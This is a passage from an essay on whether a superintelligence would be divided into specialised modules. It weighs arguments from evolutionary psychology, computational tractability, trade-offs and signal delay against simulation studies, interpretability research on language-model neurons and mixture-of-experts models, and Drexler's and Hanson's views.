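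Woodward and Cowie answer that the better design depends on how much the environment varies, how much harm mistakes do, and what resources it takes to build in each ability. The climate and social life of early humans seem to have been unstable, which would have favoured quick learning over fixed solutions. They also deny that a learner with built-in help must have built-in modules. Newborns, for example, look longer at patterns that roughly resemble a face. This bias is too crude to recognise anybody, but it gives the developing brain plenty of practice with faces, which may produce a circuit specialised for them.

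Large language models have learned grammar with no built-in language module, which shows that a general learner can do it. They learned from vastly more words than any child hears, though, and their success doesn't show that children learn grammar the same way. Carruthers also wrote that networks without local representations had succeeded mostly at recognising patterns. That may have been fair at the time, but large networks with widely distributed representations now write software and prove theorems.

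The main difference between evolution and training is that evolution must accept or reject a mutation together with all its side effects, whereas training adjusts all of a network's weights together. If a change that helps with arithmetic would harm grammar, the same adjustment can include changes elsewhere that repair the grammar, provided the training examples include both. Parts that can change separately are therefore much less necessary during ordinary training.

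When developers train a finished network on one new subject alone, it often loses some of its earlier abilities, because nothing in the new examples protects them. Developers who want to correct one behaviour in a system that millions of people use therefore face much the same problem as evolution would in changing one trait of an animal whose traits were entangled. They could mix old examples in with the new ones, or they could build the system so that the relevant part can change alone. Carruthers's argument therefore carries over to an AI that has to keep learning, but it shows only that division has a practical advantage, because at least one other remedy is available. Experiments on simulated evolution suggest something similar, since separate parts tend to appear only under some conditions.

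Even for human minds, the argument has few recent defenders outside evolutionary psychology. Villena, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, concluded in 2023 that thorough modularity was inadequately supported as a claim about what the mind contains, but suggested keeping the idea as a guide to finding new psychological traits.

### Too much to search

The argument from computational tractability is more promising for AI because it makes no mention of genes or ancestors. A process is tractable if it can finish with the time, energy and memory available. The argument runs:

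1. The mind works by computation.
2. All of its computations must be tractable.
3. A computation is tractable only if the system doing it is cut off from at least some of the information held elsewhere.
4. So the mind consists entirely of systems that are cut off in this way, and is probably modular throughout.

The worry behind the argument is that a mind has too many combinations of beliefs to check. A person with 10,000 beliefs has about 50 million pairs of beliefs and 167 billion sets of three. The total number of sets of all sizes has 3,011 digits. A system that had to check every combination before acting would never act, and a superintelligence with far more knowledge than a person would have even more combinations to check.

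But a system can have access to information without using all of it, so tractability need not require a barrier. Samuels (2005) made this objection in *The complexity of cognition*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia endorses it. Suppose a computer has to find one name in an alphabetical list of a billion. It compares the name with the middle entry, discards the wrong half, and repeats the process with the remaining half. It can find any name by looking at no more than 30 entries, even though all billion are available to it throughout.

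Carruthers gives what looks like another example, a very simple imagined system meant to show that practical reasoning could be modular. It starts from the strongest current desire, say for a drink, and searches for a belief of the form "if I do this, I will have a drink". It then checks whether the action is possible here and now. If so, it acts. If not, it looks for something that would make the action possible, and after a fixed number of steps it gives up and turns to the next desire. Almost any belief could be an input, because almost anything might turn out to be a way of getting a drink. The system is tractable because it performs only a few simple operations and has a rule for stopping. Carruthers calls it a module because its processing is so limited. That may be right, but no barrier keeps out the rest of the mind's beliefs. In a later paper, *Simple heuristics meet massive modularity*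 (2008), he accepts that research on simple rules of thumb undermines one of the main arguments for a thoroughly modular mind, at least as philosophers usually understand modularity, and proposes to re-examine what a module is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Tyler Brooke-Wilson's view that encapsulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for tractability. Route planning shows why it may not be sufficient. A planner that has access only to the distances among 20 towns is highly encapsulated, but there are still about 60 million billion different round trips through those towns. The planner needs a better method than testing them one at a time, even though it has no other information to process.

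Barriers also have to go in the right places. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that massive modularity only moves the problem of intractability to evolution, which would have had to find the workable design. For an AI, the engineers or the training process must determine in advance what each part can safely do without. If the mind will face unfamiliar problems, this may be as hard as determining it on each occasion.

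Woodward and Cowie go further and treat the problem as an argument against modules. A decision about whether to cooperate with someone may depend on their past conduct, their likely motives, who is watching and what else one has promised to do. If several encapsulated modules each handle some of these factors, something has to combine their results. A fixed order, in which each module passes its output to the next, seems too rigid for decisions that nobody could foresee. The alternative is a part that weighs all the outputs, judges which matter and chooses an action, but that is the kind of general system that modules were supposed to replace. Carruthers gives the job of combining to the language faculty. Woodward and Cowie think the same problem then arises for the language faculty, though they admit that they cannot explain how people combine the results either.

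Language models already use a method between searching everything and shutting most of it out. In the standard design, each word of a text can draw on every earlier word, and the model calculates how much weight to give each one. A text of 100,000 words has about 5 billion such pairs. That is a lot of computation, but it grows with the square of the length, whereas the number of possible combinations of words doubles with every added word. Nothing in the text is permanently out of reach, and the model's selection changes from one word to the next. Tractability requires a superintelligence to make selections of this general kind. A permanent barrier is one way to select, and it takes little computation, but it excludes the same information even when that information matters.

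### Specialists against generalists

A general system that finds what it needs in time might still lose to specialists. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on the website The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues that nobody can optimise every dimension of a mind at once, just as with anything else that is engineered, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would. Squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but are dim in other ways. Machines as a class can run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, but two hundred years after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

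The neuroscientist Erik Hoel takes the idea further. According to Kaura's *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, Hoel thinks of mental abilities as linked sliders, where raising one usually lowers others. Better attention, for example, might mean worse memory. Hoel expects specialists to outcompete any broad intelligence because they can sacrifice the abilities they don't need.

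The phrase "no free lunch" comes from theorems that David Wolpert, partly with William Macready, proved in the 1990s. They show that, averaged over all possible problems, no method of search or learning does better than any other. For example, a machine is given the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and must predict the third. There are eight possible strings, and each opening pair is followed once by a 0 and once by a 1. Any rule for predicting the third digit from the first two, including one that assumes the pattern will continue, is therefore right for exactly four of the eight strings.

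In the real world, however, the eight strings aren't equally common. In a desert, a third sunny day usually follows two others, and a rule that relies on such regularities will do well on many real problems while failing on imaginary ones that nobody needs to solve. The theorems rule out a mind that is best at every conceivable problem, but they don't show that a generalist must lose to specialists at medicine, engineering and law, which have much in common.

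The advantage of a generalist over specialists depends heavily on how much their tasks have in common. Suppose that each of ten tasks takes ten units of learning, and that six of those units are the same for every task, covering skills such as reading, arithmetic and a grasp of cause and effect. Ten separate specialists need 100 units. A generalist needs 6 + 10 × 4 = 46, and can use the other 54 to get better at all ten tasks. If the tasks share nothing, the saving disappears. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why it is unsafe to draw conclusions about AI from squirrels, which have little room for abilities beyond those they already have and cannot learn by reading.

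Kaura accepts that trade-offs exist but denies that they would keep an AI close to the human level. Many of our own limits come from having a body. A larger brain would use more energy and have trouble passing through the birth canal, but these bodily constraints don't apply to a data centre. People who are good at one kind of mental task are also usually better than average at others, which we wouldn't expect if improving one ability meant weakening another. This pattern doesn't settle whether the mind is modular, because specialised systems might share components, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, and a good component would then help with several tasks.

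Where two ways of thinking really conflict, Kaura suggests that an AI could switch between them. A person whose good memory gets in the way of original ideas can do little about it. An AI might turn down the interfering part, think of something original, and then turn the part back up to check the details. The trade-off would then last only as long as the task. An AI could also combine its specialists' work more efficiently than people do. Human experts have to explain themselves in speech or writing, which is slow and vague, and each has spent years learning much of what the others know. An AI's modules could exchange results in a form they could use directly, and would need to duplicate less knowledge.

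This is a good reply to the claim that human intelligence is near some limit. But an AI that turns its modules up and down still has a divided mind, so Kaura and Kelly disagree much more about how capable such a mind could become than about whether it would have parts. Kelly expects people to combine specialised ways of thinking into "societies of mind" that solve problems we cannot. The open question between them is about the part that must judge which module suits an unfamiliar problem and how to interpret its answer. Skill at a specialised task doesn't include this kind of judgment. For example, a chess program can beat every human player but has no way to decide whether chess is worth playing. Kaura admits that building this ability to choose would not be easy.

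Of these arguments, the one about specialists probably carries over best, because machines face trade-offs as animals do. But it supports only the claim that a superintelligence would have good reason to use specialised systems for the tasks where they perform better, just as an accountant uses a calculator. It could keep these systems inside itself, build them when needed, or borrow someone else's, and in each case a general system could still be in charge.

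### How far apart the parts are

Physical distance is a different kind of reason for division, and a stronger one if the AI is large. The fastest signals take about a millisecond to cross a human brain. A neuron that fires 200 times a second has five milliseconds between firings, so a fast signal can cross the brain before a neuron on the other side fires again.

Signals travel through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. A signal takes 0.5 microseconds to cross a site 100 metres wide, and in that time a processor running at 1 gigahertz, or a billion cycles a second, completes 500 cycles. A signal sent halfway round the Earth, about 20,000 kilometres, takes 0.1 seconds, or 100 million cycles, and the reply takes just as long.

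These delays are short in seconds but long relative to the speed at which each part works. If we treat one processor cycle as equivalent to one firing of a neuron, the delay across the site is like a delay of two and a half seconds between the two sides of a human brain, and the delay across the planet is like one of nearly six days. Faster components make these relative delays longer. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reports his estimates that digital components could work ten million times faster than neurons but communicate only about two million times faster. At those speeds, a digital component would complete about five times as many steps as a neuron does while its signal covers the same distance.

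Even at the speed of light, a signal would need about 0.07 seconds to go halfway round the Earth. An AI that spans the planet and has to react within a few thousandths of a second must therefore let each site decide for itself, and better software can't change that. Over such short periods, the sites would be almost independent of each other, like the rooms in Simon's building.

The sites could be independent in this way even if they all ran identical copies of one general system and had the same aims. The reading group's notes give the example of a shop employee who sees someone stealing chewing gum. The employee can respond at once without consulting head office, because head office worked out the procedures months earlier. Copies with the same goals and procedures could act consistently in a similar way, at least until something happened that the procedures didn't cover.

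A cable can have a long delay and still carry an enormous amount of data per second. Simon observed that nerves and telephone wires allow strong interactions between things that are far apart, so nearness becomes a poor guide to which parts belong together. Two computers on opposite sides of the world might exchange more data than either does with anything nearby. They would count as a single part if we grouped computers by traffic, even though a message and its reply would take at least 0.2 seconds.

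An AI also doesn't have to spread out. It could avoid the longest delays by staying in a single building, though it would then have less hardware and would lose everything if the building burned down. Even in a planet-wide system, the delays would matter only for urgent tasks. Controlling a machine or stopping a cyberattack may leave no time to consult another continent, but a week spent designing a drug leaves time for about three million exchanges between opposite sides of the Earth.

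## Whether trained networks divide themselves

Researchers can check whether separate parts appear in networks that nobody divided on purpose. Some evolve small networks in simulation, which usually produces networks without clear divisions unless something in the set-up favours separate parts. Others examine large language models after training.

### Goals that change in parts

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, proposed that separate parts evolve when the environment keeps changing but its subproblems stay the same. They evolved small logic circuits with four inputs. One goal was to turn the output on when exactly one of the first two inputs was on and exactly one of the last two was on. The other goal replaced "and" with "or". Under a fixed goal, evolution produced circuits that worked but had tangled wiring. When the goal alternated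 every 20 generations, the circuits evolved one unit for each pair of inputs and a third unit to combine the results. Only the third unit had to change when the goal changed, whereas a tangled circuit might have needed many mutations at once.

Kashtan and Alon reported a similar effect in neural networks with an eight-pixel "retina". Certain patterns on the left four pixels count as objects, as do certain patterns on the right four. The goal alternates between detecting whether there is an object on both sides and whether there is one on either side. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) used the same task and also found more modular networks when the goals alternated fast enough. They point out that nobody knows how many natural environments change in this way. Members of the project described in Callum McDougall's *Selection Theorems* (2022) tried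 to reproduce the retina result and tentatively concluded that it did not replicate. They suspected that a network switching rapidly between two goals might adapt to that particular switch without developing separate parts.

Language models get little of this pressure in their main stage of training. The goal is always to predict the next word, and each adjustment of the weights averages over a huge mixture of text, including code, recipes and court judgments, so the network never has to switch between goals. Later stages, which train the model to hold conversations or complete tasks, do change the goal, but they come one after another and don't alternate every few steps.

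Another evolutionary scenario is closer to what a language model faces. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) describes simulated gene networks in which the same genes had to produce different patterns of activity under different conditions, as genes do in different tissues. Modularity arose when the genes had to produce a new pattern while keeping the old ones. A language model must similarly use one set of weights to continue a computer program in one conversation and a letter of condolence in another. This resemblance gives some reason to expect specialisation even when goals don't change, though a simulated gene network is very different from a language model.

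### Charging for connections

Clune and colleagues were mainly interested in a different pressure. Connections in a brain take up space and use energy, and long ones delay signals, so natural selection should favour brains with less wiring. They suspected that modularity might be a side effect of this pressure.

To test this, they evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations on the retina task. The networks always had to decide whether there was an object on both sides. In 50 runs, only the share of correct answers affected which networks reproduced. In another 50, selection also favored networks whose connections had a lower total squared length, but it applied this criterion only a quarter of the time.

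The median Q, which measures how far connections fall inside groups, was 0.42 for networks evolved with a penalty on connections and 0.18 for those evolved without it. In 56 percent of the runs with the penalty, the best split of the network into two groups separated the left pixels from the right. This never happened without the penalty. The networks evolved with the penalty also performed better, with a median score of 100 percent against 98. When the researchers took networks with perfect scores and changed the question from "both sides" to "either side", those evolved with the penalty needed a median of 3 generations to adapt, while the others needed 65.

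A further search found perfect networks with both tangled and modular wiring, so selecting for performance alone does not push a tangled population that already answers correctly toward modularity. Among perfect networks, though, those with the least wiring are modular. Making mutations delete connections ten times as often as they added them did not produce modular networks, so the effect depended on selection against extra wiring.

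But the cost also raised Q on a task with no natural division, which was to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on. So part of the effect must come from economical wiring, whether or not the task has parts. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* reaches the related conclusion that a moderately modular pattern of connections doesn't show that the groups do different jobs, and that making them do so may require extremely narrow links between them.

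Standard AI training doesn't penalize connections in this way. Many developers use weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, but in its usual form it acts like a penalty on the square of each weight, which favours spreading a signal across several connections. One connection of strength 1 has a penalty of 1² = 1, while two parallel connections of strength 0.5 have a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and can carry the same total signal. Moving data between chips does take time and electricity, but developers deal with that when they design the system, and the error that training reduces doesn't include it. If a penalty on connections is a large part of why brains are modular, we have less reason to expect an AI to be modular.

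### The learning method matters

In an earlier set of simulations, *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* (Bullinaria, 2001) found that whether modular networks outperformed non-modular ones depended on how the networks learned. Each network received a five-by-five grid of pixels showing one of nine shapes in one of nine positions, and had to identify both the shape and its position. Brains use partly separate pathways for these two tasks, and earlier work by Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn had suggested that separate pathways make the tasks easier to learn.

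Each network had 18 hidden units, which sit between the pixels and the answers. A unit could connect to the "what" answers, the "where" answers or both. Evolution determined how many units of each type a network had and how fast its connections learned. The connections started at random and learned during the network's lifetime. The population held 200 networks of different ages, and those that learned faster tended to survive and reproduce.

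When the networks learned by reducing the squared difference between their answers and the correct ones, evolution nearly eliminated the shared units, which seemed to confirm the advantage of separate pathways. Bullinaria then changed the measure of error to cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. With this measure, evolution produced completely non-modular networks, and they learned clearly better than the modular ones.

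The likely reason lies in the size of the corrections. Suppose an output y should have been t. For the kind of output unit that Bullinaria used, the correction passed back into the network is proportional to

- (y − t) × y(1 − y) with squared error, and
- y − t with cross-entropy.

If the output is 0.01 and should be 1, the first expression has a size of about 0.0098 and the second 0.99, roughly a hundred times as much. So squared error gives the weakest corrections to some of the worst mistakes. A unit serving two tasks often receives conflicting corrections. A method that corrects mistakes poorly may need separate units to avoid the conflict, while a better method can work around it. Bullinaria did not test this explanation, though he did remark that an efficient learning algorithm ought to be able to handle such conflicts.

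Language models also learn by reducing cross-entropy, so the simulations in which modularity disappeared match them more closely, but the comparison is still weak. With 36 hidden units, the squared-error networks only sometimes evolved modularity, which suggests that part of the original result came from a shortage of units. Bullinaria also noted that real tasks are much harder than those in the simulations, and that on harder tasks even a good learning method might benefit from separate parts.

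### Forty-six tasks in six language models

Large language models can be tested on harder tasks, and the most thorough test so far is in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). Neuroscientists have found that people use largely different brain networks for language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and logic, physical reasoning, and reasoning about other people. Han's group asked whether language models separate the same four domains. They assembled 46 tasks (20 formal, 8 linguistic, 9 physical and 9 social) and ran them on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, which are adjustable numbers, mostly weights.

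Every task consisted of pairs of problems that differed slightly but had different answers. One pair was "The keys on the table", which should continue with "are", and "The key on the table", which should continue with "is". To find out which neurons mattered for a task, the researchers used a method called attribution patching. A neuron here is a unit that produces a single number, its activity, and each model had between 1.3 and 2.5 million of the kind they studied. The method has four steps:

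1. Run the original problem through the model and record every neuron's activity.
2. Run the alternative problem and record the activity again.
3. Calculate how much a small change in each neuron's activity would shift the model's preference between the two answers. This quantity is the gradient.
4. Multiply the difference in the neuron's activity by its gradient, and add up the results over all pairs in the task.

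Suppose a neuron's activity is 3.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its gradient is 0.2. Its score for this pair is (3.0 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.5. A neuron scores zero if it has no influence on the verb or is equally active for both words. The method is approximate because it assumes that the effect of a change in activity is proportional to its size. But it scores all the neurons together, whereas testing them one by one would take over a million runs per problem.

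For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Overlap averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. If each task has 2,000 important neurons, two tasks share about 460 of them within a domain and about 120 across domains. Two sets of that size chosen at random would share about two.

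The researchers then tested whether the neurons affected the answers. They took the important neurons for one task, ran the model on a different task, and replaced those neurons' activity with what it would have been on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

Formal reasoning has a large influence on these averages because its 20 tasks supply about two-thirds of all the same-domain pairs and it showed the largest drop, 32.0 points. The drop was 20.4 points for language, 16.0 for physical reasoning and 7.9 for social reasoning, though the social reasoning result was not statistically significant. If each domain counts equally, the average drop is about 19 points instead of 26. Language was the most separate domain, since disturbing its neurons lowered performance on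 tasks in other domains by less than half a point.

In one example, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models, to compare a rubber band left in a hot car with one kept at room temperature. When they switched off its language neurons, it reached the right physical conclusions in faulty grammar, and when they switched off its physical-reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions.

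According to Han and colleagues, the earlier paper *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) found some separation between the handling of linguistic form, such as grammar, and the use of language for reasoning and recalling facts. It treated all kinds of reasoning as one category, so it could not show whether different kinds of reasoning were separate from each other.

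### The comparison with GPT-2

Tasks in one domain also share a vocabulary. Physical problems mention objects and materials, while social ones mention people and feelings, so a model might use similar neurons for tasks in the same domain without doing any physical or social reasoning. To check, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an old model with only 124 million parameters. It could solve the language tasks but almost none of the others.

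An answer counted as correct only if the model got both versions of a problem right, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance. GPT-2 did this on 77 percent of language problems but only 3 percent of formal, 5 percent of physical and 9 percent of social ones. It fell so far below chance in those three domains because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions. Its important neurons overlapped 2.7 times as much within domains as across them, but most of the effect came from language. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to about 1.6, at the edge of statistical significance.

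This is good evidence that the method doesn't create the four domains by itself. It is weaker evidence of what does create them, because GPT-2 is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, was trained differently and was never trained to follow instructions. Also, if a model's preference hardly changes between two versions of a problem, there may be little relevant computation for the method to find. Comparing one large model at different stages of its training would isolate the effect of learning a skill much better.

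The researchers also measured how similar the prompts were in wording and meaning. Grouping the tasks by the best of these measures recovered the four domains only about half as well as grouping them by shared neurons, so vocabulary doesn't fully explain the result. Format may explain some of the overlap among seven of the nine physical tasks, which all give two solved examples followed by a new case. But the arithmetic problems shared many neurons even though some were written in symbols and others in words.

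### How deep the divisions go

The choice of the top 0.1 percent makes a large difference to how divided the models look, though it doesn't create the pattern. Han and colleagues repeated both tests with smaller and larger sets of neurons:

| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
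| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

The overlap figures are averages over the six models, while the accuracy figures come from Qwen2.5-32B alone, with the domains weighted equally. Same-domain overlap is more than five times cross-domain overlap in the top row but only 1.4 times in the bottom row. Some of this decline is unavoidable because larger sets share more neurons. But disturbing the top 5 percent for one domain lowers accuracy in the others by nearly 17 points, which is much more than "little effect on other parts". These models seem to have small specialised cores surrounded by a lot of shared machinery.

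The size of the effect also depends on how the neurons are disturbed. Replacing a neuron's activity with its value from the alternative problem gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. Setting the activity to zero is closer to what happens when a part fails, and in Qwen2.5-32B it did much less damage. The drop in performance shrank from 32.9 points to 6.2 on formal reasoning tasks, and from 19.6 to 8.5 on language tasks. Performance still dropped several times more on tasks in the same domain than on other tasks, so the specialisation is real. But even within a domain, losing the neurons that matter most for one task left performance on the others largely intact.

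Not all the divisions follow domains. *Weight Patching (2026)* examined six instruction-following tasks in several Llama models and found that few of the most important neurons were shared by all or most of the tasks, although the tasks were of the same general kind. Similarly, in Han's figures, more than three-quarters of a task's top neurons are typically not among the top neurons for another task in the same domain. These models might contain many small, partly overlapping clusters, loosely grouped into the four domains.

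Research on single neurons doesn't settle whether networks divide into larger parts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that about nine in ten neurons in one open model have a single main job, if positive and negative activity count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If these findings hold widely, specialised parts will be easier to locate. But a neuron with one clear job, such as registering that a noun is plural, may be useful in grammar, arithmetic and law alike. A network made entirely of such neurons could still have no larger part that can be removed without damaging everything else.

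Some networks also lack a feature that engineers expect of modules, that one copy can be used wherever it is needed. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for the smallest set of weights that a trained network needed for a given function by learning a mask, which keeps some weights and switches off the rest. When common networks of the time needed the same function in two places, they tended to learn it twice, in different weights. Where this happens, correcting one copy leaves the other unchanged, so the same system can be right in one context and wrong in another. The networks studied were far smaller than current language models, which do reuse concepts across languages.

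### Interference as the cause

A need to limit wiring cannot explain the specialisation in these models, because their training does not penalise connections or active neurons. Han and colleagues propose that the specialisation arises to prevent interference. In their example, a model predicting the last words of a detective novel may need to rule out suspects by deduction, work out people's motives and judge whether a bullet could have passed through a window, all while following the grammar. If the same neurons represented all of this at once, the signals could become impossible to tell apart. Interference can also happen during learning, when an adjustment that improves physical reasoning disturbs neurons needed for reading emotions. Separate groups of neurons would reduce both problems.

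The explanation is plausible, but ordinary training can repair damage to one ability while it improves another, and Bullinaria's networks learned best without any separation. Interference during processing may therefore be the stronger part of the explanation. Han's experiments don't test either part. A test would have to vary how often a model needs two kinds of reasoning at once, keep everything else the same, and measure whether the separation grows.

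Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, offer evidence against interference as the origin. They trained a 410-million-parameter model from scratch and applied attribution patching after every weight update. Two nearly identical tasks required a noun to agree with "this" or "these", one with regular plurals such as "boys" and the other with irregular plurals such as "men". Before training, when the weights were still random, these tasks already shared 15 percent of their top neurons, about 3.6 times the researchers' baseline. The network had not yet learned anything, so it could not have organised itself to prevent interference.

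The finding is weaker evidence against the interference explanation than it appears, because near-identical sentences will activate similar sets of neurons even in a random network. The explanation has to account for the separation of unlike tasks, and these tasks are very similar. Training also greatly increased the initial overlap, which rose to between 53 and 61 percent within about 80 steps, mostly in two sudden jumps. The evidence comes from two runs of one small model, and most of the conclusions depend on one grammatical construction.

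Another of their results supports Han's group. The model improved on grammar but not on physical or social problems, and only the language domain developed lasting organisation beyond the baseline. Except briefly early in training, four physical tasks shared about as many neurons with tasks from other domains as with each other. GPT-2 showed much the same pattern. Specialisation in a domain seems to develop as a model learns to solve problems in it, though the reason is not yet settled.

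### From six models to minds in general

Han and colleagues conclude that modularity may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems. They compare their finding with convergent evolution. Bats and whales evolved echolocation separately, which suggests that it solves a common problem well. Brains and language models might have arrived at similar divisions for the same reason.

The comparison is weaker because language models did not develop independently of brains. They learned from text that people wrote, and people tend to write about machines and about feelings in different ways and in different places. A network could pick up divisions from that text that a mind without it would never develop. The six models are also not independent of each other, since they all use the same basic design and their training text must overlap heavily. A better test would be a network that became skilled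 at many unrelated tasks through trial and error, with no human examples.

The four domains also came from neuroscience before anyone looked inside a model. When the researchers had an algorithm group the tasks by shared neurons, the groups matched the domains well, but they had told it to form four groups and had chosen every task to represent one of the four domains. They also acknowledge that many of the tasks have not been tested in brain scanners, so some of the match is only with where neuroscientists would expect the tasks to fall. In *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead grouped neurons together with the topics of the text that engaged them, without fixing the human domains in advance. Such searches could reveal divisions that have no counterpart in people. A system that also designed proteins and computer chips might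 well have such divisions.

Even allowing for these objections, training on a broad range of problems can produce functional specialisation without any instruction to specialise and without the energy constraints that a brain faces. That is a good reason to expect some specialisation in a superintelligence trained in a similar way, and it weakens the view that specialised parts are merely an accident of biology.

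This specialisation is not evidence of encapsulation. The important neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and later layers, and in this design each layer adds its results to a running record that every later layer can use. The neurons are much more like Barrett and Kurzban's enzymes, which do specialised work in a common pool of molecules, than like Fodor's sealed-off systems. The findings don't suggest loose coordination either. In the detective novel, the specialised neurons are useful only because their results can jointly determine the next word, and the same training on the same goal shaped all of them.

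### Experts that are often not specialists

Developers deliberately build divisions into some language models. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several blocks of neurons, called experts, and a small network called a router selects which of them will process each token (a word or piece of a word). Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and uses two of them for each token, so only about 13 billion of its roughly 47 billion parameters are used for any one token. Developers adopted the design mainly to save computation.

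Early mixtures of experts were closer to the panel of specialists that the name suggests. Bullinaria describes work from 1991 in which Jacobs, Jordan and Barto trained a mixture of experts on the "what" and "where" tasks, and the experts learned to divide the two between them. In modern language models, the division is often much harder to interpret. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang et al., 2024) compared how the model routed biology papers, philosophy papers and other kinds of text, and found no obvious division by topic. The router did respond to the form of the text. For example, it often sent the indentation in computer code to the same experts.

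One reason is that the router makes a separate choice for every token at every layer, so a single sentence about a kidney may pass through all eight experts several times. Another is that developers usually train the router to spread the work fairly evenly, because an idle expert wastes memory and an overloaded one delays the rest. A medical expert would be idle during most conversations and overloaded when the model is used in a hospital. The easiest way to keep every expert busy is to divide the work by features that occur in all text, such as punctuation, word endings and common words.

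Experts can become more specialised in other designs. Muennighoff and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, trained a model with 64 small experts per layer and found that some were used much more for particular kinds of text, such as scientific papers or computer code. They found much less specialisation in Mixtral. The amount of specialisation depends on the number of experts, the training and the rules for sharing work, so we can infer little about it from the mere presence of experts.

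Developers can also train for specialisation directly. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2026) gave each layer of a language model four experts, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. Training began with examples that assigned each kind of work to the intended expert. According to a summary by Han and colleagues, the models kept their reasoning performance and became easier to interpret and steer. For instance, a user could send more work to the social expert and less to the logical one.

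For models of that size, then, dividing the work along human lines seems to have little downside, and a developer who wants to inspect or adjust one ability has a reason to do it. The experts still read from and write to the same running record, and they are trained together as parts of one model. A company that instead connected separately trained models would have to supply those links itself.

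## Superintelligence assembled from separate systems

Eric Drexler expects companies to connect separately built systems on a scale that would amount to superintelligence. The superintelligent ability would belong to the whole collection, much as an industry can build an airliner though no one person in it can.

### Drexler's services

Drexler starts from how people make AI instead of from what a mind is. A service, in his sense, is a bounded job that a system does for a person or for another system, such as translating a document. His argument has three steps:

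1. AI research and development is a set of tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. These tasks depend on each other only loosely, and none requires competence at everything.
2. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate these too. Each can become a service with a limited job to do and limited resources to do it with.
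3. Some of these services will work out what people want and then develop and test new services to supply it. When nothing covers a task, they can produce something that does. The collection can therefore grow to cover every task, although no member of it can do everything.

In this scenario, AI speeds up AI development, but no system rewrites itself. One set of services builds another, and developers can test each new service before anyone uses it.

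A service may still need very broad knowledge. Drexler gives the example of translation, which could benefit from a deep understanding of psychology, history and chemistry. A translation system with that knowledge would use it to translate, and would be finished once the text was translated. He sees little point in modelling such a system as an agent with plans for the world's future.

Anyone who expects superintelligence will probably grant the assumption in the second step, but Drexler's argument doesn't show that the services would come from separate systems. He defines a service by what it does and deliberately leaves open how it works inside, so one general model could provide three services by translating a contract, designing a chip and testing a program. His argument does give good reason to think that superintelligent ability doesn't require a single agent running everything.

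### Thousands of tools or a few insights

Whether a superintelligence would be assembled from separate systems depends partly on what intelligence consists of. If it means having thousands of different tools, a superintelligence will be a huge collection of them. If it comes mostly from a few insights into how to build a mind, one compact system could have all of it. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in blog posts, mostly from late 2008, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Their main question was whether one AI could suddenly outstrip the rest of the world by improving itself, but much of that argument depended on what intelligence consists of.

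Hanson's favourite case is Douglas Engelbart, who led a team in the 1960s that built computer tools and used them to build better ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Hardly anyone has had such a lead in so powerful a technology, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concludes that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. In a 2010 post he compares minds to cities. Nobody could make a vastly better New York from a single brilliant theory, because a city works well when many interdependent details are right.

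Yudkowsky thinks biology suggests that general intelligence may be like a machine that becomes far more powerful once its last gear is in place. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. People don't have a hundred times a chimpanzee's computing power or a thousand times as many genes for building a brain, but the difference in what the two species can make is enormous. He calls this only a light suggestion, because humans and chimpanzees have been separate long enough for many smaller changes to have added up.

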